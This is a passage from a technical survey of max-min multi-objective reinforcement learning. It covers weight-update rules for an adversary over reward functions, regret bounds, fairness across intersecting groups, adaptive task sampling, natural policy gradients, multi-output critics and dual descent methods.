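All three rules move weight toward the third reward function, but only the multiplicative update keeps the other three weights above zero. Its weights never reach zero unless they start there, but they can come very close, and they then recover only by a constant factor per round. Suppose one weight has shrunk to a millionth of another. If its return is now lower by 2 and η_w is 0.1, it needs about 70 rounds to catch up. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (2026) notes that a related rule may also slow down near the edge of the simplex, because the entropy function behind the divergence has no derivative there.

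Existing experiments do not isolate the effect of the weight-update rule. Byeon and colleagues tested GGF-PPO, which jumps to new weights, and the method of Park and colleagues (2024), which updates them by projection, on traffic-light control. With four objectives and symmetric traffic, the methods' lowest returns were −1731 and −1681, respectively. They were −3501 and −3510 with asymmetric traffic, and −21,663 and −23,663 with sixteen objectives. The two methods also train their policies differently, so these differences can't be attributed to the weight updates.

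### Why the average policy is nearly max-min

The case for small, steady updates rests on regret, a measure of how the adversary's changing weights compare with the best fixed choice in hindsight:

Regret = Σ_t Σ_k w_{t,k} V_k(π_t) − min over k of Σ_t V_k(π_t).

The first term is the total weighted return that the learner earned. The second is what the total would have been if the adversary had put all its weight on a single reward function throughout, choosing it after seeing all T policies. A rule has no regret if this difference, divided by T, tends to zero whatever the policies are.

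Suppose each π_t comes within ε_P of the best possible weighted return for w_t. Let v* be the max-min value, and let the mixture policy draw one of π_1 to π_T with equal probability. The rest of the argument consists of two inequalities.

- The dual function never falls below v*, so the learner's average weighted return is at least v* − ε_P.
- The mixture's return under reward function k is the average of V_k(π_t) over the rounds. By the definition of regret, the lowest of these averages is at least the learner's average weighted return minus Regret/T.

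Together they give

lowest return of the mixture ≥ v* − ε_P − Regret/T.

The argument does not depend directly on the number of states or the form of the policy, which matter only through ε_P and the accuracy of the estimated returns. It therefore applies equally to a table, a linear policy and a neural network. Eaton and colleagues prove in the same way that the average of the weights is close to optimal for the adversary.

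*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) applies this argument to an apprentice who observes an expert but does not know the reward function, only that it is some weighted average of k known features. The adversary picks the weights that make the apprentice perform worst relative to the expert. Without an expert, this becomes the max-min problem, with the features as reward functions. The algorithm updates the weights multiplicatively, solves for a near-optimal policy in each round and returns the mixture of these policies. If every estimated return is off by at most ε_F, the guarantee weakens by 2ε_F.

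They add that anyone who wants a single policy can find one in the mixture that satisfies the guarantee. This works because their setting has one true reward function, and at least one policy in the mixture must do as well on it as the average does. The same reasoning does not hold for the minimum of several returns. In the running example, the mixture may contain only a_1 and a_2, neither of which guarantees anything. Only the mixture has the guarantee, so it matters how much storage the mixture needs.

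### How many rounds, and why K hardly matters

For the multiplicative update there is an explicit bound. If all returns lie in an interval of length R, then

Regret ≤ (ln K)/η_w + T η_w R²/8.

*MetaCURL* (2024) states this for R = 1, and *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the general version from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's 2006 textbook.

The proof of the bound starts from equal weights and gives each reward function a score, exp(−η_w × the sum of its returns so far). Each score starts at 1, so the total starts at K, and each weight is the corresponding score divided by the total. In each round, the logarithm of the total falls by at least η_w times the weighted return, minus a correction of at most η_w² R²/8. After T rounds, the total is still at least as large as the score of the reward function with the lowest sum, so its logarithm has fallen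 by at most log K plus η_w times that sum. Combining these two limits on the fall and rearranging gives the bound.

The step size that minimizes it is η_w = √(8 ln K / T)/R, which makes the average regret at most R √(ln K / (2T)). For this to be no more than a target error ε, the number of rounds must be

T = R² ln K / (2ε²).

With K = 4, returns between 0 and 10, and ε = 0.1, this comes to 100 × 1.386 / 0.02, or about 6,900 rounds. The matching step size is 0.004, so the step in the table was 25 times too large for this target. Each round includes a near-optimal policy response, so the algorithm has to solve about 6,900 reinforcement learning problems, although each can start from the previous solution. Any error in solving them adds to ε.

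The constant depends on how careful the analysis is. For the same problem, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a bound of about 27,700 rounds, *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* gives about 55,500, and Syed and Schapire's analysis, adjusted to the same range of returns, gives about 140,000. According to the first, a textbook, a tighter analysis matches a lower bound, so there is little left to gain in general. But that lower bound allows for the worst possible sequence of losses, which a learner trying to maximize its return need not produce. The dependence on ε is a bigger obstacle than the constant, since halving the error quadruples the number of rounds.

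The number of rounds depends on K only through the logarithm of the starting total. With equal initial weights, the reward function that ends up mattering most starts with weight 1/K, which can grow exponentially because the updates are multiplicative. Each doubling of K adds the same number of rounds, about 3,500 in this example, so 1,024 reward functions need only five times as many rounds as four do.

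Projected gradient descent lacks this advantage. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) gives both rules the same rate for the average iterate, an error proportional to 1/√T, but that rate omits the dependence on K. The standard Euclidean argument, starting from equal weights, yields R²(K − 1)/(4ε²) rounds, because the length of the return vector can grow with the square root of K. This is 7,500 rounds for K = 4, slightly more than for the multiplicative rule, but about 2.6 million for K = 1,024, compared with 35,000 for the multiplicative rule. Syed and Schapire report a similar saving over an older apprenticeship method by Abbeel and Ng, whose number of iterations grows as k ln k instead of ln k.

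### When the reward functions cannot be listed

When K is very large, the logarithm keeps the number of rounds manageable, but updating K weights in every round becomes impractical. Eaton and colleagues consider a population described by d yes-or-no attributes, such as race, gender and income bracket. A policy can treat each of these groups well and still neglect people who belong to a particular combination of them, so fairness also requires a guarantee for each of the 2^d intersections. With 20 attributes, the bound above requires only ten times as many rounds as with four reward functions, but the adversary would have to update about a million weights in each round, and with 50 attributes, about 10^15.

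In their model, each state belongs to some of the groups, and each of the K reward functions equals r(s,a) for states in its group and zero elsewhere. This structure makes it possible to search the groups without listing them. Eaton and colleagues assume an optimization oracle, a subroutine that takes a cost for every state and returns the group whose states have the lowest total cost. Finding that group is an ordinary optimization problem over fixed data, which is much easier than reinforcement learning.

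In the tabular setting, the adversary uses follow-the-perturbed-leader. In each round it samples one step from the learner's current policy and adds the reward to a running total for that state. It then adds random noise to all the totals, calls the oracle, and puts all its weight on the group the oracle returns. Like GGF-PPO, it selects a single reward function, but it bases the choice on the whole history plus noise, not on the latest policy. Averaged over the noise, the choice changes only gradually between rounds, which gives the method its no-regret guarantee. The number of rounds is logarithmic in the number of groups and polynomial in the number of states, but the stated bound grows with the sixth power of the number of states.

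When the state space is too large for a table, the adversary cannot add noise to every state. Instead, it keeps a list of sampled states and rewards and adds a few invented entries with random rewards. A few are enough if the groups have a small separator set, which is a set of states that includes, for any two different groups, at least one state that belongs to one group but not the other. If the groups are intersections of d attributes, d states are enough, each having all the attributes except a different one. The group "low income and over 65" excludes exactly two of these states, the one without low income and the one without age over 65, so the pattern of exclusions identifies the group. The number of rounds then grows roughly as d^2.5. The result assumes that both the oracle's problem and the learner's reinforcement learning problem can be solved efficiently, which Eaton and colleagues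 acknowledge as a limitation.

The third algorithm, FairFictRL, uses fictitious play, in which each player responds as well as possible to the average of the other's past choices. It does not need a separator set. In the example with rewards (3,0) and (0,1), responding to the average instead of the latest policy breaks the even alternation. Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges in the limit, but Daskalakis and Pan showed in 2014 that it can take exponentially long when ties break unfavorably, so there is no polynomial-time bound.

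Eaton and colleagues tested only this algorithm. They used a small graph built by preferential attachment, where new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. The agent moves along edges or stays where it is. Nodes fall into three groups by their number of outgoing edges. Those with one or two give a reward of 0.1 per step, those with three give 0.2, and those with more give 0.3. An agent that maximizes total reward goes to a node in the third group and stays there, so the other two groups get almost no reward.

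The experiment required every group to receive an average reward of at least 0.04 per step. The learner used value iteration, and the adversary estimated each group's reward from 500 episodes and put a multiplier of 25 on the most violated constraint. All three groups reached 0.04 after a few iterations and stayed at or above it for the rest of the run. The agent spread its time almost evenly over the nodes, except for long stays at the only node in the middle group. As the threshold rose, total reward fell and the three groups' rewards converged.

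The requirement was fairly demanding, since no policy could give all three groups more than about 0.055 even if moving between nodes took no time. The experiment supports fictitious play, but its three non-overlapping groups are easy to list, so it does not test the theory's intended case of exponentially many groups.

### Weights as sampling probabilities

So far, each episode has provided a return for all K reward functions. If the K returns come from separate tasks, each with its own environment, an episode provides a return for only one task, and the weights can determine which task the agent practices next. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026) develop this idea in an algorithm called DRATS, in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*. They know of only two earlier works that apply such worst-case weighting to reinforcement learning, both on language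 models.

Separate tasks can have returns on very different scales. Two of their simulated robots are Swimmer and Humanoid, and when setting up a competing method they count Swimmer as solved at a return of 90 and Humanoid at 5,000. Suppose Swimmer has reached 90 and Humanoid 1,000. An adversary comparing raw returns would put its weight on Swimmer and keep it there, because Swimmer's return is lower even though the task is already solved. A multiplicative update makes this worse, because the difference of 910 appears in the exponent and is far too large for any step size suited to Swimmer alone.

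DRATS therefore weights gaps. For each task it computes

gap_k = (V_k^ref − V_k(π)) / (V_k^ref − V_k^rand),

where V_k^ref is a reference return, ideally the best achievable, and V_k^rand is the return of a random policy. In the example, with random returns near zero, the gaps are 0 for Swimmer and 0.8 for Humanoid, and the weight goes where it should. The objective has changed too, from raising the lowest return to reducing the largest gap. That is reasonable for unrelated robots, but less so for waiting times at a junction, where a road that can never do well would have a small gap and get little attention.

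The reference return is seldom known in advance. DRATS uses the highest return observed so far, so when an agent is stuck on a plateau, the target can be a mediocre return. For tasks with a success criterion, Corrado and colleagues reduce this problem by using the theoretical maximum return until the success rate passes one half, then switching to the observed maximum.

The adversary maximizes the weighted gap minus τ_w times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from equal weights. One mirror step gives

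w_{t+1,k} proportional to w_{t,k}^(1 − η_w τ_w) × exp(η_w gap_k).

This is the multiplicative update with a pull toward equal weights. The new weights are a geometric average of the old ones and the adversary's regularized best response, which is proportional to exp(gap_k/τ_w). The pull keeps the agent practicing every task. Without it, the agent would soon have too few episodes on the neglected tasks to estimate their gaps. In most experiments, each probability also has a floor of 1/(4K). For example, with six tasks and τ_w = 1/4, if one task has a gap of 1 and the other five have gaps of 0, the best response assigns 92% of the episodes to the unsolved task, and the floor lowers this to 79%.

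The proof of the convergence theorem follows the regret argument, except that the learner only needs low regret and does not have to solve each weighted problem. Low regret here means that over T rounds, the learner's total weighted gap exceeds that of the best fixed policy by at most C√T for some constant C. If τ_w = ε/(2 ln K), the largest average gap then comes within ε of the optimum after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε².

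The experiments differ from the theorem's setting in two ways. Corrado and colleagues justify the assumption about the learner by citing online gradient descent, but the standard guarantee for that method requires concavity, which expected return lacks. They also used much stronger regularization than the theorem prescribes. Their proof allows an error of τ_w ln K from regularization alone, which is 0.45 in the six-task experiment and 1.3 in the 50-task one, where the bound is uninformative because gaps range from 0 to 1.

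DRATS did better in experiments than the theory suggests, and its gains came from the worst tasks. On the six robots, over 20 runs, it was the only method to solve both Ant and Humanoid, the two hardest. It gave Ant 40–70% of the episodes for the first 50 million steps, whereas the other methods gave it about 30% for most of training and made no progress on it. On MetaWorld's ten robot-arm tasks, it surpassed uniform sampling's final returns on the three hardest after 6 million steps. With 50 tasks, it sampled hard ones such as disassembly two to three times as often as the other methods did and reached clearly higher returns on them.

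In a four-task grid world, Corrado and colleagues also tested reweighting, which samples tasks uniformly and multiplies each task's returns by the weights DRATS would use for sampling. Both methods have the same objective in expectation, but reweighting learned much more slowly than DRATS and even more slowly than plain uniform training. Hard tasks need more data for an equally accurate gradient, in a ratio of 1 : 1.5 : 2 : 4 across the four tasks, and giving their returns more weight does not make their gradients less noisy.

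Varying τ_w between 1/16 and 1/2 made little difference, but smaller step sizes η_w consistently worked better. A solved task gets few episodes, so a small batch may contain none. The task's estimated return then defaults to zero, which makes it look unsolved, and a large step makes the agent go back to practicing a task it can already do.

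## How the learner updates a linear or neural policy

In each round the learner tries to raise the weighted return Σ_k w_k V_k(π_θ) for weights that the adversary has already chosen. These weights don't depend on θ, so the gradient of the weighted return is the weighted sum of the K policy gradients:

Σ_k w_k ∇V_k(π_θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t A_w(s_t, a_t) ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ]

Here A_w(s,a) = Σ_k w_k A_k(s,a) is the weighted advantage. The learner can sum the weighted advantages before computing a single gradient, so the gradient step itself takes hardly more computation with sixteen reward functions than with one.

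### The natural policy gradient

A step along this gradient has little effect on actions that the policy seldom takes. In a softmax policy with a separate parameter θ_{s,a} for each state and action, π(a|s) is proportional to exp(θ_{s,a}). The gradient for that parameter is d(s) π(a|s) A_w(s,a), where d(s) is the discounted frequency of visits to s, so it nearly vanishes when π(a|s) is small. This happens repeatedly in the max-min problem because the adversary shifts weight to a neglected reward function, and the actions that would increase that reward are often ones that earlier updates have made rare.

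The natural policy gradient measures the length of a step by the change in action probabilities instead of the change in parameters. Let h be the gradient above and δ the change in θ. For small δ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities, summed over discounted visits, is about δᵀFδ/2, where

F = E[ Σ_t γ^t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)ᵀ ]

is the Fisher information matrix. Maximizing h·δ − δᵀFδ/(2η), where η is the learner's step size, gives δ = ηF⁻¹h, with a pseudo-inverse if F has no inverse. For the softmax table, F⁻¹ cancels both d(s) and π(a|s), and the step becomes

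θ_{s,a} ← θ_{s,a} + η A_w(s,a).

(Papers that scale visit frequencies to sum to one have η/(1 − γ) here.) Write Q_w = Σ_k w_k Q_k for the current policy's weighted action value, as opposed to the optimal one. It differs from A_w by an amount that is the same for all actions in a state, so the new policy is

π_new(a|s) proportional to π(a|s) exp(η Q_w(s,a)).

In the one-step running example, suppose the policy plays a_1 98% of the time and a_2 and a_3 1% each, and the adversary puts all the weight on the second reward function. With η = 1, an ordinary gradient step raises the probability of a_2 from 1% to 1.07%, while a natural gradient step raises it to 17%.

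### Mirror descent in every state

This is the adversary's multiplicative update with the sign reversed. In each state, the new probabilities p maximize

η Σ_a p(a) Q_w(s,a) − Σ_a p(a) log( p(a)/π(a|s) ),

which is a mirror descent step with the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The adversary's payoff is linear in its weights, whereas the learner's return isn't concave in the policy, so the usual theory of mirror descent doesn't cover the learner directly. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, get around this with an exact formula for the difference between two policies:

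V_w(π_new) − V_w(π) = Σ_s d_new(s) Σ_a π_new(a|s) A_w(s,a)

The advantages in each state average to zero under the old policy. The exponential factor shifts probability toward actions with larger advantages, so these advantages average at least zero in every state under the new policy. The new policy's weighted return therefore can't be lower than the old policy's, whichever states it visits.

*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) instead applies mirror descent to the visit frequencies, in which returns are linear. Its update also multiplies the old probabilities by an exponential, but the action value in the exponent must include the divergence penalty at all later steps. Each update therefore requires solving a regularized decision problem, while the natural policy gradient only requires evaluating the current policy.

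The improvement guarantee applies only to the weighted return at the current weights. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022), which studies constrained problems, points out that neither the main return nor the constrained one has to improve at each step. The lowest return doesn't have to improve either. For example, a policy that plays a_1 and a_2 with probability 0.45 each and a_3 with probability 0.1 gives both returns a value of 1.45. At weights (0.6, 0.4) and η = 1, one natural gradient step raises the weighted return to 1.55, but the two returns become 1.88 and 1.06. A falling minimum during training therefore doesn't indicate a programming error.

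### Log-linear policies

Researchers call the feature-based policies introduced earlier, with π_θ(a|s) proportional to exp(φ(s,a)·θ), log-linear. Agarwal and colleagues describe a version of the natural step for this class that they call Q-NPG. The learner first fits the action values by least squares, choosing the coefficients θ_k that minimize the average of

( Q_k(s,a) − φ(s,a)·θ_k )²

over the states and actions that the current policy visits. Then it moves the policy parameters along the fitted coefficients:

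θ ← θ + η Σ_k w_k θ_k

The new policy is proportional to π(a|s) exp(η φ(s,a)·Σ_k w_k θ_k), which is the tabular update with fitted action values in place of true ones. The least-squares solution is linear in its targets, so fitting each reward function's action values separately and summing the coefficients with weights w_k gives the same update as fitting the weighted action value directly.

The policy remains a single vector of length d after any number of rounds. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with older methods that add one policy to an ensemble at every iteration, and they suggest that practitioners use those methods less because the ensemble keeps growing.

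### Compatible function approximation

The original natural policy gradient is also the solution to a least-squares regression, which fits the weighted advantage using the vector ∇log π_θ(a|s) as the features. The best coefficients u satisfy Fu = h, so u = F⁻¹h, which is the natural gradient direction. Researchers call these features compatible with the policy because they describe how small changes in θ can change the action probabilities. For a log-linear policy, they are the features φ(s,a) minus their average over the policy's actions in that state.

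Any part of the advantage that compatible features can't represent is uncorrelated with them over the policy's own visits, so leaving it out doesn't distort the gradient. However, the policy can't use that part to improve. In the running example, the one-parameter class has feature 1 for a_1, −1 for a_2 and 0 for a_3. At θ = 0 and equal weights, the advantages are 1/6, 1/6 and −1/3. The best coefficient is zero because the feature treats a_1 and a_2 as opposites while their advantages are the same. The step is therefore zero, and the policy keeps choosing a_3, the worst action, as often as the other two.

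In the max-min problem, the same features must fit the advantages for all K reward functions. The squared error of a weighted combination is at most the same weighted average of the K squared errors, so features that fit every advantage well also fit every mixture the adversary can choose. Features that fit only the average advantage lack this guarantee, because the adversary may move its weight to the reward function they fit worst.

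### Two errors and the states where they matter

The error of the fitted coefficients has two parts. The approximation error here is the squared error of the best possible coefficients. The statistical error is the extra squared error from fitting a finite sample instead of the whole distribution. Agarwal and colleagues expect the statistical error to fall at least as fast as 1/√N with N samples. *Linear Convergence for Natural Policy Gradient with Log-linear Policy Parametrization* (2022) adds that temporal-difference learning, which fits each value to the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state, can reach a given statistical error with a number of samples that depends on d but not on the numbers of states and actions.

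The learner faces a coverage problem because it measures both errors on the states its current policy visits, but the quality of its final policy depends on the states a better policy would visit. Suppose a traffic controller never lets the queue on a side road grow long. Its regression data contain no long queues, so it has to extrapolate their values. If the max-min policy would sometimes let that queue grow, the learner can't judge that policy correctly.

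Agarwal and colleagues treat coverage differently for the statistical and approximation errors. Their bound multiplies the statistical error by a number κ. This is the largest ratio, over all directions in feature space, of the features' average squared size along that direction in the better policy's states to the same average under the distribution from which the learner starts its episodes. κ is moderate if the learner's starting states vary in every direction, and a suitable starting distribution keeps it proportional to d even when there are infinitely many states. The approximation error enters the bound as a transfer error, which is the squared error of the best coefficients on the better policy's states. This error can be large even when the fit on the learner's own states is excellent.

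Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, choose the regression data in advance, so the data don't depend on which states and actions the policy visits. They fit the values on a coreset, a small set of state-action pairs that spans the feature space well. With d features, the coreset needs at most d(d+1)/2 pairs, or 5,050 for 100 features. The largest error over all states and actions is then at most about 1 + √d times the worst-case error of the best linear fit, plus a term for imperfect optimization. The coreset depends only on the features, so the learner can keep it when the weights change. However, the agent has to estimate action values at pairs that its policy may never reach, which in practice requires a simulator that can start from any state. The features must also allow a close fit at every state and action, not just on average.

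### Neural policies

With a neural network, π_θ(a|s) is proportional to exp(f_θ(s,a)), where f_θ is the network's output. The natural gradient step is still a regression on ∇log π_θ, with one feature per network parameter, so a network with 10,000 parameters has a Fisher matrix with 100 million entries. The features also change after every step.

Byeon and colleagues therefore replace the exact step with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes several ordinary gradient steps on a batch of recent episodes and discourages large changes in the action probabilities. For each observed action, PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Changes that would improve this product stop improving PPO's objective once the ratio leaves a fixed range, often 0.8 to 1.2. The only change for max-min learning is to use A_w as the advantage. The range also limits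 how fast the policy can respond to the adversary. In the example above, the natural step raised the probability of a_2 from 1% to 17%, but raising it beyond 1.2% on the same batch would not improve PPO's objective.

The main alternative, soft actor-critic, trains the policy (the actor) toward probabilities proportional to exp(Q_w(s,a)/τ), using action values from a second network (the critic). Kubo and colleagues build on it to optimize a smoothed worst-case objective. Their weights grow exponentially with each return's shortfall from an ideal value, so the smoothing parameter plays the same role as τ_w. Their method had the best average rank among recent methods on eight benchmark tasks, but the ranking measured how well a family of trade-offs covered the possible outcomes, so it is weak evidence about the lowest return of any one policy.

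The argument for steady improvement does not carry over to either substitute. The argument requires the new policy to have a non-negative average advantage in every state, which a table achieves by adjusting each state separately. A network shares its parameters across states, so a change that helps at one junction layout may hurt at another. PPO also stops after a few gradient steps without solving its subproblem, and the critic's errors have no known bound. Agarwal and colleagues extend their analysis to neural policies, but the result depends on regression errors that nobody can calculate in advance for a given network. Kubo and colleagues state that they have no theory for function approximation.

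### A critic with K outputs

A critic for the max-min problem can predict either the single number Q_w(s,a) or all K action values. The single number is out of date as soon as the adversary changes the weights, even if the policy hasn't changed. In the running example with γ = 0.9, a policy that plays a_1 80% of the time and a_2 otherwise has returns of (24, 6). Its weighted return is 11.4 at weights (0.3, 0.7) and 15 at (0.5, 0.5). A scalar critic trained at the first weights has to learn the difference. Even if it could update every state exactly, one pass might remove only a tenth of the largest error, so removing nine tenths could take 22 passes, or 230 with γ = 0.99.

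A stale critic can also rank actions wrongly. At weights (0.4, 0.6), a_2 is worth 0.6 more than a_1, and at (0.6, 0.4) it is worth 0.6 less. A learner that still uses the old values after the weights change pushes the policy toward the wrong action, possibly for many rounds. With a K-output critic, the learner only has to recompute the weighted sum, which is correct immediately if the outputs are correct. The adversary can use the same outputs to estimate the K returns, as in GGF-PPO.

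Recombining the outputs works only because they describe one fixed policy. It fails for optimal action values, which Q-learning estimates. In the one-step example, the best achievable return is 3 under each reward function alone. Averaging these returns gives 3 at equal weights, but the true maximum is 1.5 because the two returns come from different policies.

Kubo and colleagues add the same entropy bonus to all K training targets. Because the weights sum to one, every weighted combination of the targets then contains the bonus exactly once.

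The main drawback of K outputs is that they share one network, and training neglects the smaller returns unless the designer rescales the rewards. For example, if one return is about 5,000 and another about 90, a 1% error adds 2,500 to the sum of squared errors for the first and less than 1 for the second. A critic also cannot have one output per reward function when there are too many functions to list, as with the intersecting groups of Eaton and colleagues.

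### Reusing old experience

Many deep methods keep a replay buffer of past transitions and train the critic on random samples from it. If the agent stores only the weighted reward it received, the buffer fills with rewards from many different weightings, and a critic trained on the mixture estimates the value of none of them. Kubo and colleagues store the whole reward vector with the state, action and next state. The agent can then compute r_w for any weights, including ones that the adversary hadn't reached when the transition took place. The critic's target for reward function k, leaving out the entropy bonus, is

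r_k + γ Q_k(s', a'),

where a' is a fresh action from the current policy. An old transition can thus help to evaluate the current policy, because neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities depend on who chose the action.

The states in the buffer still come from older policies, so changing the weights doesn't improve coverage. If an earlier weighting kept the agent away from part of the state space, the buffer contains little data from that part. PPO is even more restrictive, because its advantages must be those of the policy that collected the batch. Within one batch, though, the learner can recompute A_w for new weights with very little computation.

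### Why the policy usually has to move faster

The adversary uses the current policy's returns as the gradient of the dual function. This is accurate only if the policy is close to the best response to the current weights. If the policy lags behind changes in the weights, the adversary may follow the wrong gradient.

The natural step makes some lag unavoidable because the policy depends on all past values. After T rounds in a table, starting from equal probabilities, π(a|s) is proportional to the exponential of η times the sum of the past values Q_w(s,a). Suppose the weights in the one-step example stay at (0.6, 0.4) for 50 rounds with η = 0.1. The policy then plays a_1 about 20 times as often as a_2. If the weights now change to (0.4, 0.6), the best response is a_2, with returns of (0, 3), and the adversary should start moving weight back toward the first reward function. But the policy's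 actual returns are about (2.8, 0.2), so the adversary moves still more weight to the second. If the weights stayed at (0.4, 0.6), a_2 would need another 50 rounds to catch up with a_1. Because the adversary keeps moving weight to the second reward function, the policy switches to a_2 sooner, but by then the weights have gone much too far, and the same thing happens in reverse.

Small weight steps reduce the overshoot. In the convergence proof of Byeon and colleagues, the policy's step size is proportional to a small number ε and the adversary's to ε², though any exponent above one would also work. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* uses a constant policy step of 2 log|A| and a multiplier step of 2(1 − γ)/√T. With three actions, γ = 0.9 and 10,000 rounds, the two steps are about 2.2 and 0.002.

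Lu and colleagues bound how far the policy can lag behind the changing multipliers in a constrained problem when it takes one entropy-regularized natural step per round. The lag after each round is at most (1 + γ)/2 times the sum of the previous lag and a drift term proportional to the latest change in the multipliers. If the drift stays constant, the lag settles at no more than (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the drift, which is 19 times for γ = 0.9 and 199 times for γ = 0.99. Problems with long horizons therefore need weights that change much more slowly.

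The first exception is an adversary that responds almost instantly to a slow policy. This turns the game into gradient ascent on the minimum return, which has only the weak guarantee described earlier. The second exception is that the players can move at the same speed if there is enough regularization. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses one step size η for both players. Its policy is deterministic, with continuous actions. In each state, the new action maximizes the regularized advantage minus ‖a − π(s)‖²/(2η), which is a mirror step with squared distance. Quadratic penalties on the actions and on the multiplier make the updates converge, up to the function approximation error.

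The result relies on regularized action values that are concave in the action, a condition few neural critics satisfy. It also assumes that no single state has positive probability. Under this second assumption, deterministic policies can match every randomized one, because random variation in the state can replace random choice of the action. In the running example, a controller with a noisy sensor could choose between a_1 and a_2 based on a late decimal of the reading. A smooth network would have trouble representing such a rule.

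### What is known for one fixed reward

An actor-critic learner in the max-min game updates the critic, the policy and the weights at the same time. Until recently, the critic and policy were hard to analyze together even without the weights. Most proofs with good sample complexity either held the policy fixed while the critic caught up or assumed that every policy produced during learning explores the whole state space. *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (Hamza and Chen, 2026) removes both restrictions for the tabular case with one fixed reward function.

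In Hamza and Chen's algorithm, a fixed behavior policy collects a single long stream of experience. At every step, the learner moves its policy a small fraction of the way toward a target, such as the natural policy gradient update, and the critic corrects its estimate for the current state and action. The two step sizes shrink at the same rate, but the policy's must be a small enough fraction of the critic's. The number of samples needed for the final policy to be within ε of optimal is proportional to 1/ε², up to a logarithmic factor, which is the best possible dependence on ε. The only assumption about exploration is that some policy can get from every state to every other. The sample bound has very large constants, including a factor of 1/(1 − γ)^14 in the better of the algorithm's two versions, which is 10^14 for γ = 0.9. Hamza and Chen think this dependence can be improved.

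The proof tracks two errors, the policy's distance from optimal and the critic's distance from the current policy's true values. Each error shrinks on its own but also adds to the other. The critic's target changes whenever the policy does, and Hamza and Chen bound this change by the two errors plus a small term for updates that are not fully greedy. The target therefore stops changing as the policy approaches the optimum. With suitable step sizes, each error shrinks by more than it adds to the other, so their sum goes to zero.

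A changing reward breaks this argument in two places. When the adversary changes the weights, the target of a scalar critic jumps by Σ_k (w_{t+1,k} − w_{t,k}) Q_k, however good the policy is. A critic with K outputs avoids the jump. But the optimal policy also moves, so a policy that was optimal before the change may no longer be, whichever critic is used. The proof would need to include a third error, for the weights, and show that it shrinks fast enough to offset its effect on the other two.

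Hamza and Chen also leave function approximation open. A critic can diverge when it is trained with function approximation, off-policy data and targets built from its own estimates, a combination known as the deadly triad. Corrected forms of temporal-difference learning prevent this by adding a second set of critic variables. Learning a policy for a single fixed reward then takes three coupled updates, and updating the adversary's weights would add a fourth.

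## Methods that solve for the policy before moving the weights

The adversary needs the returns of a policy close to the best response. Dual descent obtains them with two nested loops. The inner loop improves the policy for fixed weights until it is nearly optimal, and the outer loop then moves the weights once.

### One pass through the loop

Each pass has four steps:

1. Fix the weights w_t and combine the reward functions into the single reward r_w.
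2. Nearly solve the entropy-regularized problem for r_w.
3. Estimate the gradient of the dual function g_τ at w_t.
4. Move the weights a distance η_w against the gradient and project them back onto the simplex.

The second step relies on a soft version of the Bellman equation:

U(s) = τ log Σ_a exp( [ r_w(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) U(s') ] / τ )

The logarithm of the sum replaces the maximum over actions and approaches it as τ tends to zero. Each application of the right-hand side multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99, a hundredfold reduction can take about 460 applications. The inner loop usually needs fewer, because it starts from the solution for the previous weights, and the weights have changed only slightly since then.

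The average of U over the starting states is the value of the dual function. The output is the policy for the final weights, so the agent doesn't have to store a mixture. Lu and colleagues, who study constrained problems, run the inner loop once more after the last weight step to make sure this policy is accurate.

The approach comes from constrained problems. Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2021) showed in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* that entropy regularization makes the dual function smooth enough for accelerated gradient descent. Park and colleagues (2024) developed a max-min version that learns from observed transitions and does not require the transition probabilities.

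### A slope from twenty perturbed networks

Park and colleagues (2024) had no formula for the gradient of g_τ, so they estimated it by fitting a plane to the function's values at random points around the current weights. They thought that changing one weight at a time and measuring the difference would be too sensitive to noise.

Their learner uses soft Q-learning, which trains a network on stored transitions toward the target

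r_w(s,a) + γ τ log Σ_a' exp( Q(s',a')/τ ).

After a short initial phase with equal weights, the algorithm does the following at every time step:

- It draws 20 perturbed weight vectors w_t + σu_n, where σ = 0.01 and the entries of u_n are independent standard normal numbers.
- It makes 20 copies of the Q-network and trains each for one gradient step with its own perturbed weights, using the same batch of 32 transitions for all of them.
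- From each copy it estimates g_τ, as the average of τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/τ) over starting states.
- It fits a linear regression of the 20 estimates on the 20 weight vectors and uses the slope as the gradient.
- It discards the copies, takes a projected step and trains the main network for three gradient steps with the new weights.

The weight step size starts at 0.01 and shrinks in proportion to 1/√t.

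If the function values were exact, the slope would converge, as the number of copies grew, to the gradient of a slightly different function, the average of g_τ over the random perturbations. This Gaussian-smoothed function is convex and lies between g_τ and g_τ + σL_0√K, where L_0 bounds the steepness of g_τ. Minimizing it therefore gives slightly wrong weights.

The earlier example of two actions with rewards (3,0) and (0,1) shows the size of this bias. With τ = 0.1, exact dual descent ends at weights where the policy plays the first action a quarter of the time, and both returns are 0.75. Smoothing with σ = 0.01 moves the final weights a little, so the policy plays the first action 24.5% of the time and the lowest return drops to about 0.736. A smaller σ would reduce the bias, but it would also make the differences between the copies' values smaller and harder to distinguish from noise.

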